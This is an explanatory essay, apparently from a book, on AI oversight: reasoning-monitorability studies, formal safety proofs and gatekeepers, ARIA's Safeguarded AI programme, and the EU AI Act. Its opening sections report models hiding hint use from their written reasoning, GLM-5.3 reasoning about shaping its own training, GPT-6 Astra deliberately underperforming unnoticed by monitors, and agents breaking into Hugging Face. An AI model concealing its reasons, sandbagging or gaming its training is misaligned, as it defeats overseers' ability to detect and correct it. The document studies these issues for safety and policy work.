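Readable text helps an inspector only if it at least partly reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers test this by introducing something that influences the answer and checking whether the text mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then often chose A for new questions where it was wrong. The researchers read 426 explanations for these wrong answers, and all but one justified the answer without mentioning the pattern.

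Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had such training. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In a separate experiment, they rewarded a model for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six training set-ups it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

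These figures are a poor guide to how well a monitor would catch a long, harmful plan. A model can follow a hint in one step without writing anything down, so the experiments mostly measure whether it habitually mentions the hint. Korbak and colleagues make this criticism of faithfulness tests in general. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study announced in December 2025, used a broader set of tests and found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning did better than those that saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

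The low percentages matter more for simple errors. If the automatic grid switcher put too much trust in one faulty sensor, it could do so in a single step and give a sensible-sounding reason for cutting off a district. An investigator who relied on the written reasoning would probably look in the wrong place.

### What GLM-5.3 wrote about its training

Written reasoning can also reveal things that nobody planted. In October 2026 the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). In the cases Apollo describes, the model seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

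This would be very hard to detect from behaviour, since a model that acts well because of its training may do exactly the same thing as one that acts well to influence its training. The text gave researchers a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the reasoning caused the actions. GLM-5.3 also did not have to write this reasoning down, so the absence of such reasoning from another model's text would be weak evidence that the other model does none.

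Readable reasoning also helped investigators of the Hugging Face break-in work out what the agents had been doing. OpenAI has since said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

### Less readable models in 2026

The opportunity has proved about as fragile as Korbak and colleagues feared. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text and stresses that most of the evidence comes from tests in which people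 told the model to evade monitoring.

The same document reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. This is encouraging if the flags were based on what the models did, but if they were based partly on the written reasoning, some of the difference may be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

Other companies have reported similar difficulties. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible, and that Anthropic has raised concerns about its Mythos models. It also notes that OpenAI, in a report on misbehaving agents, printed plain-language interpretations beside the agents' own reasoning, presumably because readers could not follow the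 original. The companies' results are difficult to compare because each company uses its own tests.

It is unclear how much of Astra's decline comes from its design. The Information reported that Astra uses a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, but Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, a joint first author of the 2025 paper who now works at OpenAI, attributes the decline to growing intelligence. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that explanation, though it fits the evidence that ordinary models reason more internally as they grow. If it is right, a ban on looped transformers would not have kept Astra as readable as Sol.

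### A rule against unreadable reasoning

The main argument for a rule is that companies may be unable to keep reasoning readable on their own. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a coordination problem. If reasoning in vectors gives the same performance for less money, each developer may adopt it for fear that a rival will, even if all of them would prefer to keep using text. They call the cost of staying readable the "monitorability tax". A rule would remove the fear of being undercut, at least among the companies it covers. Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it set for other developers.

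Such a rule could be a design rule that limits opaque serial depth, or a performance rule that requires developers to show that their monitors work. Participants in an online debate, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, argue for each ("neuralese" is slang for reasoning in vectors). One participant proposes a performance rule under which laboratories could use a model internally only if it fails to carry out difficult sabotage tasks unnoticed, even when testers have tried hard to get it to succeed. Developers could build the model however they liked and monitor it with any interpretability tools they actually use. The rule would allow latent reasoning if it turned out to be harmless.

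A reply in the same debate favours a limit on the design. By the time anyone can run the sabotage tests, the company has paid for the model and wants to release it, so its staff will be under pressure to interpret doubtful results favourably. The tests also cover only the misbehaviour somebody thought to include, whereas people reading the text sometimes notice things they weren't looking for, as with GLM-5.3. The first participant answers that it is easier to stop a design once there is clear evidence against it. But that evidence may come late, because the first latent-reasoning model might be as easy to monitor as its predecessor, and the harm might appear only as later generations improve faster at reasoning without text. By then the company would have built its products around the design.

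An inspector can check a limit on depth. Depth is a property of the network's structure, so someone can calculate it before training begins, and Redwood Research thinks outside evaluators could verify a company's figure by interviewing employees, without seeing the design. The limit would force long chains of reasoning to pass through the text, but not short ones, such as following a hint. It also would not guarantee that the text gives the model's real reasons.

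Training can also change what a model writes in its reasoning without changing its behaviour. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore advises developers to avoid training reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal (*Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2026). A legal duty to show models' reasoning to inspectors could make the problem worse, because it would give companies a motive to make the reasoning look innocent. For a similar reason, Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend showing the reasoning to users. A second rule could forbid training on the reasoning directly, but training a model to give nicer answers may also alter its reasoning, since the same weights often produce both.

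If a company spends $1 billion a year running its models and a looped design would save 50% to 90% of that, keeping the ordinary design costs it $500 million to $900 million a year. The real cost could be far smaller, since the savings in those studies may not carry over to frontier models. A strict rule may also make models less safe, because it would close off research into training the reasoning directly. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that some ways of doing this would make models behave better.

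The agency would also have to choose the maximum depth. A limit just above the depth of today's ordinary models would stop most looping, but it might also block a conventional network with more layers. Models could still do more within each pass as they improve. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how monitorable a model must be for safe use in a given field, so for now the agency would largely be guessing where to set the limit.

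## Proving AI safe, and the British programme that funded it

If a rule required models to keep reasoning in words, inspectors could read the reasoning but would still have to interpret it. Advocates of verifiable designs want to replace that interpretation with a mathematical proof that a system stays within stated limits. A regulator could then ask the developer for the proof and run a small program to check it. In 2024 a British public agency committed £59 million to this idea, but by the end of 2025 it had cancelled the part of the plan that was supposed to produce the AI.

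### Three parts and a certificate

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the idea. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who later led the work on Scientist AI. They begin with the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. They want AI engineering to go through a similar change.

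Their framework has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes. In the formal version, the specification is a function that takes the world model and the system's way of choosing actions, and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets burnt. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result is within a permitted range.

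Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but checking one is usually quick. Few people can see at a glance that 8,051 is not prime, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can multiply them to check. A proof certificate works like those factors. It contains enough information for a short program to confirm the result, and people can inspect that program line by line. An untrustworthy AI can therefore search for the proof, because a false one will fail the check.

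Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale of rigour. The scale for world models runs from having no model, through a learned simulator that nobody can interpret, to models that human experts have fully audited or derived from the laws of physics. At the top of the scale for specifications is one that encodes everything people might want in any situation, which nobody knows how to write. A regulator who required AI to be "guaranteed safe" would also have to specify the level a system must reach on each scale.

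### A battery and an adviser

Suppose a neural network decides how fast to charge a large grid battery, and the battery becomes a fire risk above 45°C. Engineers put a few lines of ordinary code between the network and the charger.

```
every minute:
    if the thermometer reads above 44°C:  switch the charger off
    otherwise:                            let the network choose the charging rate
```

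The specification is that the battery never exceeds 45°C. The world model consists of three statements: the thermometer is accurate to within 0.2 degrees, charging heats the battery by at most 0.5 degrees a minute, and the battery does not warm up while the charger is off.

The proof assumes that the battery starts at no more than 44.7°C. If the thermometer reads 44 or less, the true temperature is at most 44.2, so a minute later it is at most 44.7. If the thermometer reads above 44, the charger switches off and the temperature does not rise. Either way, the battery is still at or below 44.7°C after a minute, and the same reasoning applies to every minute after that.

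The proof doesn't depend on how the network makes its choices. It holds for a stupid network, a brilliant one or one with hidden goals, as long as the network can reach the charger only through this code. Advocates call a check in this position a gatekeeper.

Now suppose the network advises people instead, and the specification is that it never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues use a chatbot of this kind to show where specifications become difficult. A man asks whether he should leave his job to look after his mother. Whether the answer harms him depends on his savings, his marriage, his mother's illness and next year's job market, so the world model would have to cover all of these. No instrument measures harm, so people might disagree about whether he ended up worse off even if the forecast were perfect.

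The engineers could choose something easier to measure, such as whether users later say they regret the advice. In ordinary use, regret probably accompanies harm. But a capable system trained to avoid regret might learn to persuade people that they had chosen well, and the verifier would still certify the system. Alternatively, the engineers could require only that the system never give advice it believes to be harmful. The verifier would then have to determine what a neural network believes, which interpretability tools cannot yet do reliably.

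A general formula does not avoid the problem. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for the British programme, gives this example of a specification, put here in words:

```
probability that someone comes to harm who would have
been unharmed if the AI had done nothing   <   1 in 10,000
```

Somebody still has to define "harm". The formula also needs two forecasts, one of what will happen if the system acts and one of what will happen if it does nothing. For the battery, both forecasts are mostly about temperature. For the adviser, the second means predicting how the man's life would go without the advice.

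### What a one-in-a-million certificate is worth

A good specification still leaves the risk that the world model is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certificate puts the battery's chance of starting a fire during its working life at one in a million, assuming the model is right. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the model omits something important, such as a blocked air duct that lets the battery heat up with the charger off. If an omission leads to a fire 10% of the time, the total risk is

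```
0.99 × 0.000001  +  0.01 × 0.10  =  0.00100099
```

or about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the figure on the certificate, and practically all of it comes from the possible omission. A stronger proof that cut the certified risk to one in a billion would leave the total at about one in a thousand, while halving the chance of an omission would halve it. A regulator who receives such a certificate should therefore spend most of the available time on the world model. (The bound for Scientist AI has a similar gap, because it treats the ideal predictor's view of the evidence as correct.)

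Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model should include uncertainty about itself. In their simple example, the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, so a system proved safe for *n* steps has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of being safe in reality. If each step is an hour and ε is 0.01%, this lower bound is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. The true figure could be much higher, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm, but a guarantee of only 42% is of little use.

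This is one reason they suggest approving systems for short periods. They also want monitors that compare the world with the model while the system runs. If the battery warms up while the charger is off, the model is wrong, and a simpler backup controller should take over. These measures help when the error is detected in time, but they don't provide a way to set a figure like the 1% in the example. That figure is a judgement about how well people understand batteries, and the verifier cannot calculate it.

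### Why no checker works on every program

Some critics object that computer science has already ruled out proofs of safety. They usually cite Rice's theorem, published in 1953. It states that no program can decide correctly, for every program it might receive, whether that program's behaviour has a given property. (The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.)

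Suppose a universal checker could tell, for every program, whether it would ever open a certain valve. For any program P that has no access to the valve, we could write a new program that runs P and opens the valve when P finishes. Checking the new program would then show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can work this out for every P, so the universal checker cannot exist.

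The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. The battery's gatekeeper is a program, and its proof took a paragraph. A checker can be right every time it outputs "safe", provided it may output "don't know" for programs it cannot analyse. It will then reject some safe programs, and their developers will have to rewrite them more simply. Steve Omohundro, one of the 17 authors, has likewise argued that engineers don't need to verify software in general, because they can design their own so that it can be verified.

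Rice's theorem also applies only to what a program does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) notes that facts about a program's structure, such as its size, remain decidable. Inspectors can therefore check a limit on a network's depth in a way they can't check a requirement to be harmless.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that the difficulty returns when a system can rewrite itself. He proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that a safety certificate can stay valid automatically only for a narrow system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A developer could avoid this problem by refusing any change that comes without a new proof. He counts such measures as sacrifices, and this one would indeed delay some improvements and block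 others, but many people would accept that for a system that runs a power station.

### Two critics and the replies

In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson argued mainly that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms people worry about happen in the physical world. His example was the Perseverance rover. Engineers formally checked that its Mars landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only around 20% of the risk to software, so the proof did not address the other 80% or so.

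Dickson was especially sceptical of a proposal by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark for machines that make DNA only after a proof of safety. He argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating several years of its effects in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell.

Omohundro replied that nobody had proposed such a simulation. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else, whoever gives the instructions. The reply is convincing but fairly modest, because the biologists on the board still have to decide what is safe.

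Nora Ammann, another co-author, gave a more ambitious answer. A world model does not have to be exact if it errs on the side of caution. The battery model works this way, since "at most 0.5 degrees a minute" sets a limit without predicting the temperature. For a virus, Ammann would check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell and reject every virus that might, even though this would exclude some useful gene therapies. The check would be far easier than simulating a body, but it would require biologists to know every route into a cell, and a gene for a toxin could pass a test designed for viruses.

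Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that the proof describes the machine in front of them, rather than a similar one with an altered chip. An inspector would face the same question on every visit. Ammann proposed using cryptography to tie a certificate to a particular system, but acknowledged that people would also need to trust the hardware.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks its advocates overclaim. Even a model with a few billion weights, which he calls very small, is far too large for verification tools. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that it matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. He also doubts that AI-written, verified software could replace general AI,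 since explicit programs are unlikely to beat machine learning at what it does best.

Ammann largely agrees with him about the weights. The approach she defends applies the guarantee to actions that pass through a gatekeeper, so the network behind it can be any size. On the second objection, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model they are at least written down. This helps a regulator, because an inspector can use a thermometer and a stopwatch to test the claim that charging heats the battery by at most 0.5 degrees a minute. A developer's general assurance that the product is safe is not specific enough to test in this way.

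Hatfield-Dodds's complaint in a later exchange is harder to answer. He said the approach's advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether it is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. Ammann had already conceded part of this. She considers power grids and supply chains a good fit and chatbots a poor one, because natural language is too open. Hatfield-Dodds added that anyone who really had a guarantee would not need to monitor the running system. That argument is flawed, because the monitor checks the assumptions behind the proof, but it is a reasonable objection to the word "guaranteed".

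Both sides want more verified software in important infrastructure, so they are closer than the titles of their talks and papers suggest. They disagree about how much of the danger from advanced AI such verification would remove, and better proofs cannot settle that disagreement.

### What people can verify in 2026

Researchers verify some neural networks directly, and they hold a yearly competition for their tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest competition, which again compared how fast the tools are and how well they scale.

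A typical task is to prove that no small change to a picture will change the label a network gives it. The verifier cannot test every change, so it tracks ranges of values through the network. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each copy it, and the output is the first copy minus the second. The output is always 0. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each copy will calculate an output range of −1 to 1. This range is correct but too wide to be useful, and the excess tends to grow with every layer.

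Verifiers can narrow the range by splitting the problem into cases where each neuron is either on or off. With 300 undecided neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the tools need ways to rule out most cases at once. One classic test problem is a set of networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Tools can also prove narrow properties of some image classifiers with millions of weights, but those classifiers are still thousands of times smaller than GPT-3.

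Proof is further along for ordinary software than for AI. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, which took roughly 20 person-years to prove. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter. But the effort a proof takes has generally grown steeply with the size of the program, so few companies have paid for one.

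AI is making proofs easier to find. By early 2025, its success rate on a standard set of competition problems had risen from 26% to 63% within a year. In 2026 AI models solved famous open problems, and several of the proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Start-ups are applying the same idea to code. One of them, the London company Sequent, raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules (Dina 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*).

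Proving that an AI will act safely requires a larger model of the world than proving a theorem or verifying code, so success with those doesn't mean that safety proofs are next. A theorem about numbers needs no world model. Once mathematicians agree that the Lean statement expresses what they meant, a checked proof settles the matter. A proof about code needs a small world model, because the processor and memory have to work as described. Attackers have broken into some verified systems through the hardware, for example by reading a row of a memory chip so often that bits in the neighbouring row change.

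A proof about an agent's conduct needs a model of everything the conduct might affect. To prove that an agent's messages will never crash another company's server, for example, a developer would need a description of the server that included any undiscovered flaws. Bug-free code also doesn't guarantee acceptable conduct. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done so even if their software had contained no bugs.

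For a bounded task such as charging the battery, an inspector can recognise a verified gatekeeper by running the checker, reading the specification and measuring whether the assumptions hold. Its protection also depends less on the network's capability than that of the other designs does, although a more capable network may be better at finding whatever the world model left out. Changes after delivery can undermine this protection as easily as that of the other designs. If a technician runs a second cable to the charger, or the supplier updates the code, the certificate no longer describes the installed system.

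### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds research it thinks would probably not happen otherwise. It presented its Safeguarded AI programme in April 2024. ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, directed the programme, and ARIA named Bengio as its scientific director.

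Dalrymple wanted to use powerful AI to build safer AI. Some models would help experts write the world model and specification, and people would review every change. A training loop would produce a system that was easy to verify, while another model searched for the proof. If a small trusted checker accepted the proof, the system could go into use. Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate such a system on at least one real problem by the end of the programme, such as balancing an electricity grid, planning supply chains or improving clinical trials.

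Dalrymple intended each of the programme's three technical areas to challenge a claim made by sceptics. The first, a language for models and proofs, was aimed at the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The second, on machine learning, was aimed at the claim that AI which provably meets such a specification could not compete economically. The third, putting systems into use, was aimed at the claim that nobody would adopt them.

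Dalrymple also had a larger aim, an international agreement to use the most advanced AI only behind gatekeepers. He analysed this with a simplified game in which each player can hold back or race ahead, and holding back is attractive only if the wait is short and brings reasonable benefits in the meantime. He thought an agreement could become stable if gatekept AI delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI and made the world safe enough for unconstrained AI within 15 years.

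### The £18 million that ARIA did not award

In June 2025 ARIA invited proposals for the main part of the machine-learning work. The call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million to a single organisation to turn leading AI techniques into a general-purpose workflow for producing verified systems. The organisation had to be a British non-profit with strong security and a board committed to the public interest. Companies and universities could set up or support such a body but could not host the work themselves. One reason for this caution, already given in the plan, was that the same research could make AI easier to misuse.

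Applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages and secure conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. The deadline was 1 October, and ARIA planned to announce its choice on 17 November so that work could begin in early 2026.

On 28 November ARIA published *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview in which Dalrymple explained why there would be no award. He had told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. The technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately. Dalrymple says he had not considered stopping so late in the process, but he quickly agreed, as did the chief executive.

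His reason was the speed of AI progress. Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, the evaluation group, showed the same pattern. He now expected ordinary commercial models to soon have many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop. He thought it more useful to improve the tools those models would use to write and check proofs.

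ARIA then dropped its next planned call for applications in physical systems such as power grids, though it let existing projects finish. The programme's web page in mid-2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to provide AI than general access through a chat window. This made most sense if developers kept the most dangerous models away from the public. But ARIA concluded that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that such models "might not be made openly available". If attackers can already get powerful AI, strengthening the systems they might attack becomes more urgent.

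Ammann took over as programme director and published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce verified software and models. She considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and aims instead to make society more resilient. Cybersecurity comes first, partly because AI is making attacks easier and partly because HACMS showed that verified software can withstand them. Grids, transport and medical devices remain planned for later.

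The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the original machine-learning area as cancelled and invites proposals from "blue teams". These teams are to use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate "red team" will attack each system they produce. The attacks test the weak point of any proof, because the red team can exploit whatever the world model omits.

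The new aim is close to what Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both considered worthwhile, although ARIA has not said that they persuaded it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS and so might naturally favour this kind of work, became ARIA's chief executive during the change, but Dalrymple was already proposing a verified firewall while she was waiting to start.

### What the bet shows

ARIA's change of course is poor evidence about whether gatekeepers work. ARIA cancelled the award before any team had built the general workflow, so the sceptics' claim that verified AI could not compete remains untested. The failure was in the 2024 plan's forecast that a specialised team would have to develop certain abilities. Less than two years later, the plan's author no longer thought so. He follows the field closely and could consult many of its leading researchers, so an official making the same forecast for a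 law would probably not have done better.

The new plan also assumes that commercial models will supply what the cancelled team would have built. So far, this has gone well for proof search. But the £18 million was also meant to create a secure non-profit whose board would decide what to release, and better commercial models do not provide one. Ammann also says it is an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they become hard to steer, they may still write valid proofs, but people will have to be more suspicious of their help with specifications and world models, which no checker can certify.

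ARIA could change course cheaply because it had paid in stages. It first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare proposals, and held back the main award of £18 million. The applicants lost a good deal of work, but the £18 million was still available. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and staged funding made this one easy to correct with fairly little loss. The tools for writing and checking proofs also survived the change, because they are as useful for a firewall as for a power grid. ARIA cancelled the parts that depended most on a particular view of how AI would develop.

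A regulator would have found this much harder. Suppose Parliament had accepted the 2024 plan and made gatekeepers mandatory for all advanced AI in infrastructure from 2027. By now the law would require a workflow that ARIA had stopped funding. Ministers would need a consultation and new legislation to change the law, and companies that had already paid to comply might lobby to keep the requirement. Few people would want a regulator to rewrite its rules as quickly as four people at ARIA cancelled the award, because companies need time to adapt and the public needs a chance to object.

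A government therefore takes a smaller risk when it funds a design than when it requires one, because other developers do not have to adopt a design that may turn out to be a mistake. But they can also ignore a design that turns out to be safer, and developers under competitive pressure may well do so.

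## The EU AI Act: a law that tried to list techniques

When ARIA cancelled its award, few people besides the applicants had to change their plans, but the European Union's AI Act binds every company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever the company is based. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most governments had issued only non-binding guidelines.

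The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then negotiated over it for three years, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. ChatGPT was released about halfway through this process, so the successive drafts are a good record of what well-advised legislators foresaw and what they missed.

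### Three kinds of technique

Under the 2021 proposal, software had to pass two tests to count as an AI system. It had to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, in pursuit of objectives that people had set. Its developers also had to have used at least one technique from an annex with three entries:

- machine learning, including deep learning and reinforcement learning
- approaches based on logic and stored knowledge, such as expert systems
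- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and methods of search and optimisation

According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the definition is as "technology neutral" as possible and the annex provides legal certainty. The Commission could update the list without a new law.

Under the law, a system's risk depended mainly on the purpose intended by its provider, the company supplying it. Using a listed technique was not enough to make a system risky. Another annex listed sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing students and serving as a safety component in the electricity supply. Systems for these uses were "high-risk", and their providers had to meet requirements on data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The Commission let providers choose the technical means of meeting these requirements.

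The third entry in the list of techniques caused the most trouble because it included statistical approaches, and an engineer who fits a straight line to last winter's electricity demand in a spreadsheet is using one. Slaughter and May's *In the global race to regulate AI* reports criticism that the definition was broad enough to capture simple software, and ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act* says national governments shared this concern. On 6 December 2022 the Council adopted a text that kept only machine learning and the logic- and knowledge-based approaches (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). Parliament preferred a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2023, *European Parliaments Negotiation Position on the Artificial Intelligence Act*).

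The final definition is close to the OECD's and names no technique. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

The list failed because the technique used to build a system is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The list didn't fail for lack of a newer technique, since "machine learning" covered GPT-3, ChatGPT and every agent described so far. But the same entry also covered spam filters, and no update to the annex would have separated them from the agents in the Hugging Face break-in.

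### General-purpose models and 10²⁵ operations

Sorting systems by intended use had a more serious flaw, because a general-purpose model has no single use. The same model can write a poem, rank job applicants or operate a switch. The drafters could have known about such models, since outside developers had been using GPT-3 for about ten months when the Commission published its proposal. But they probably underestimated how many products would soon depend on a few of them.

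Governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before ChatGPT made it famous. Commenting on the Council's text, the employers' federation BusinessEurope complained that regulating general-purpose AI broadly "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". That described the problem fairly, since the approach relied on knowing how a system would be used. In May 2023 two parliamentary committees agreed on duties for the makers of "foundation models". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called this perhaps the most significant change to the draft. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June, according to Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2023).

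The final Act therefore has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is a product that uses a model. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* calls this distinction somewhat artificial. The rules for model makers are in their own chapter, which sets stricter duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm.

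To identify those models, the Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Developers often estimate the total like this:

```
operations  ≈  6 × weights × tokens of training text

GPT-3:           6 × 175 billion × 300 billion    ≈  3 × 10²³
a larger model:  6 × 200 billion × 8.4 trillion   ≈  1 × 10²⁵
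```

Training GPT-3 took about a thirtieth of the compute set as the threshold. Part of the threshold's appeal is that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. The developer must notify the EU's AI Office when it expects to exceed the threshold.

But the count measures how much computation went into training, and better training methods can produce the same ability with less. The Institute for Law & AI makes this objection to a Californian law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and adds that public data do not show whether the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in exceeded that threshold. The count also doesn't depend on design, so a goal-free predictor like Scientist AI would face the same presumption as a model trained to persist at long tasks if both had used the same amount of computation.

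The law's computing threshold has a perverse effect on weight-sparse models, which need at least 100 times the usual computing power to train. A general-purpose sparse model no more capable than GPT-3 could take 3 × 10²⁵ operations or more, so the law would presume that it posed a systemic risk, even though an inspector would find it easier to understand than most smaller models.

The Act allows for mistakes in both directions. A developer can argue that its model does not deserve the label, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold. The Commission's criteria include how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use, so the drafters did not treat computation as the only source of danger.

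### Explanations without interpretability

Several articles of the Act seem to require an interpretable design. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output. Article 14 requires that people be able to notice malfunctions, override the output and stop the system. Article 86 lets people seriously affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output ask the deployer for an explanation.

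Suppose a bank refuses a loan after an AI system scores the application. The applicant can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The bank might answer that the score counted heavily and that three missed payments had lowered it. To give that answer, the bank needs to know something about how inputs affect scores, but nobody has to trace a calculation through the network. (Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, so it would give nothing to the residents of a district that the automatic grid switcher had cut off.)

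None of these articles requires a model whose internal workings people can read. A provider could meet them with an ordinary network, good instructions, tested error rates and a clear display. It was sensible not to require more, because interpretability tools can find some faults but cannot yet rule faults out. The weakness, as Basu and colleagues objected, is that the Act does not make providers prove that their human overseers catch errors.

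### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities. In July the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December that year to start marking their output as AI-generated.

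The Act favours old designs. A supplier that sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply can keep selling the same design without meeting those rules, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. The supplier of the grid switcher could therefore still sell its 2026 version in 2029. A significant redesign would end the exemption, even if it made the product safer.

The same amendments bring back a list of techniques for a much narrower purpose. Outside assessors check some high-risk systems, and officials will use codes for different AI technologies to record which ones each assessor is competent to judge. An error in this list might send a system to the wrong assessor, but it would not affect which systems the law covers.

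When legislators added a new prohibition, they described a result instead of a technique. The amended Act bans systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, if the provider intends this use. It also bans systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless the provider has taken adequate precautions. The ban applies to any technique, including ones not yet invented.

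### Agents without a fixed purpose

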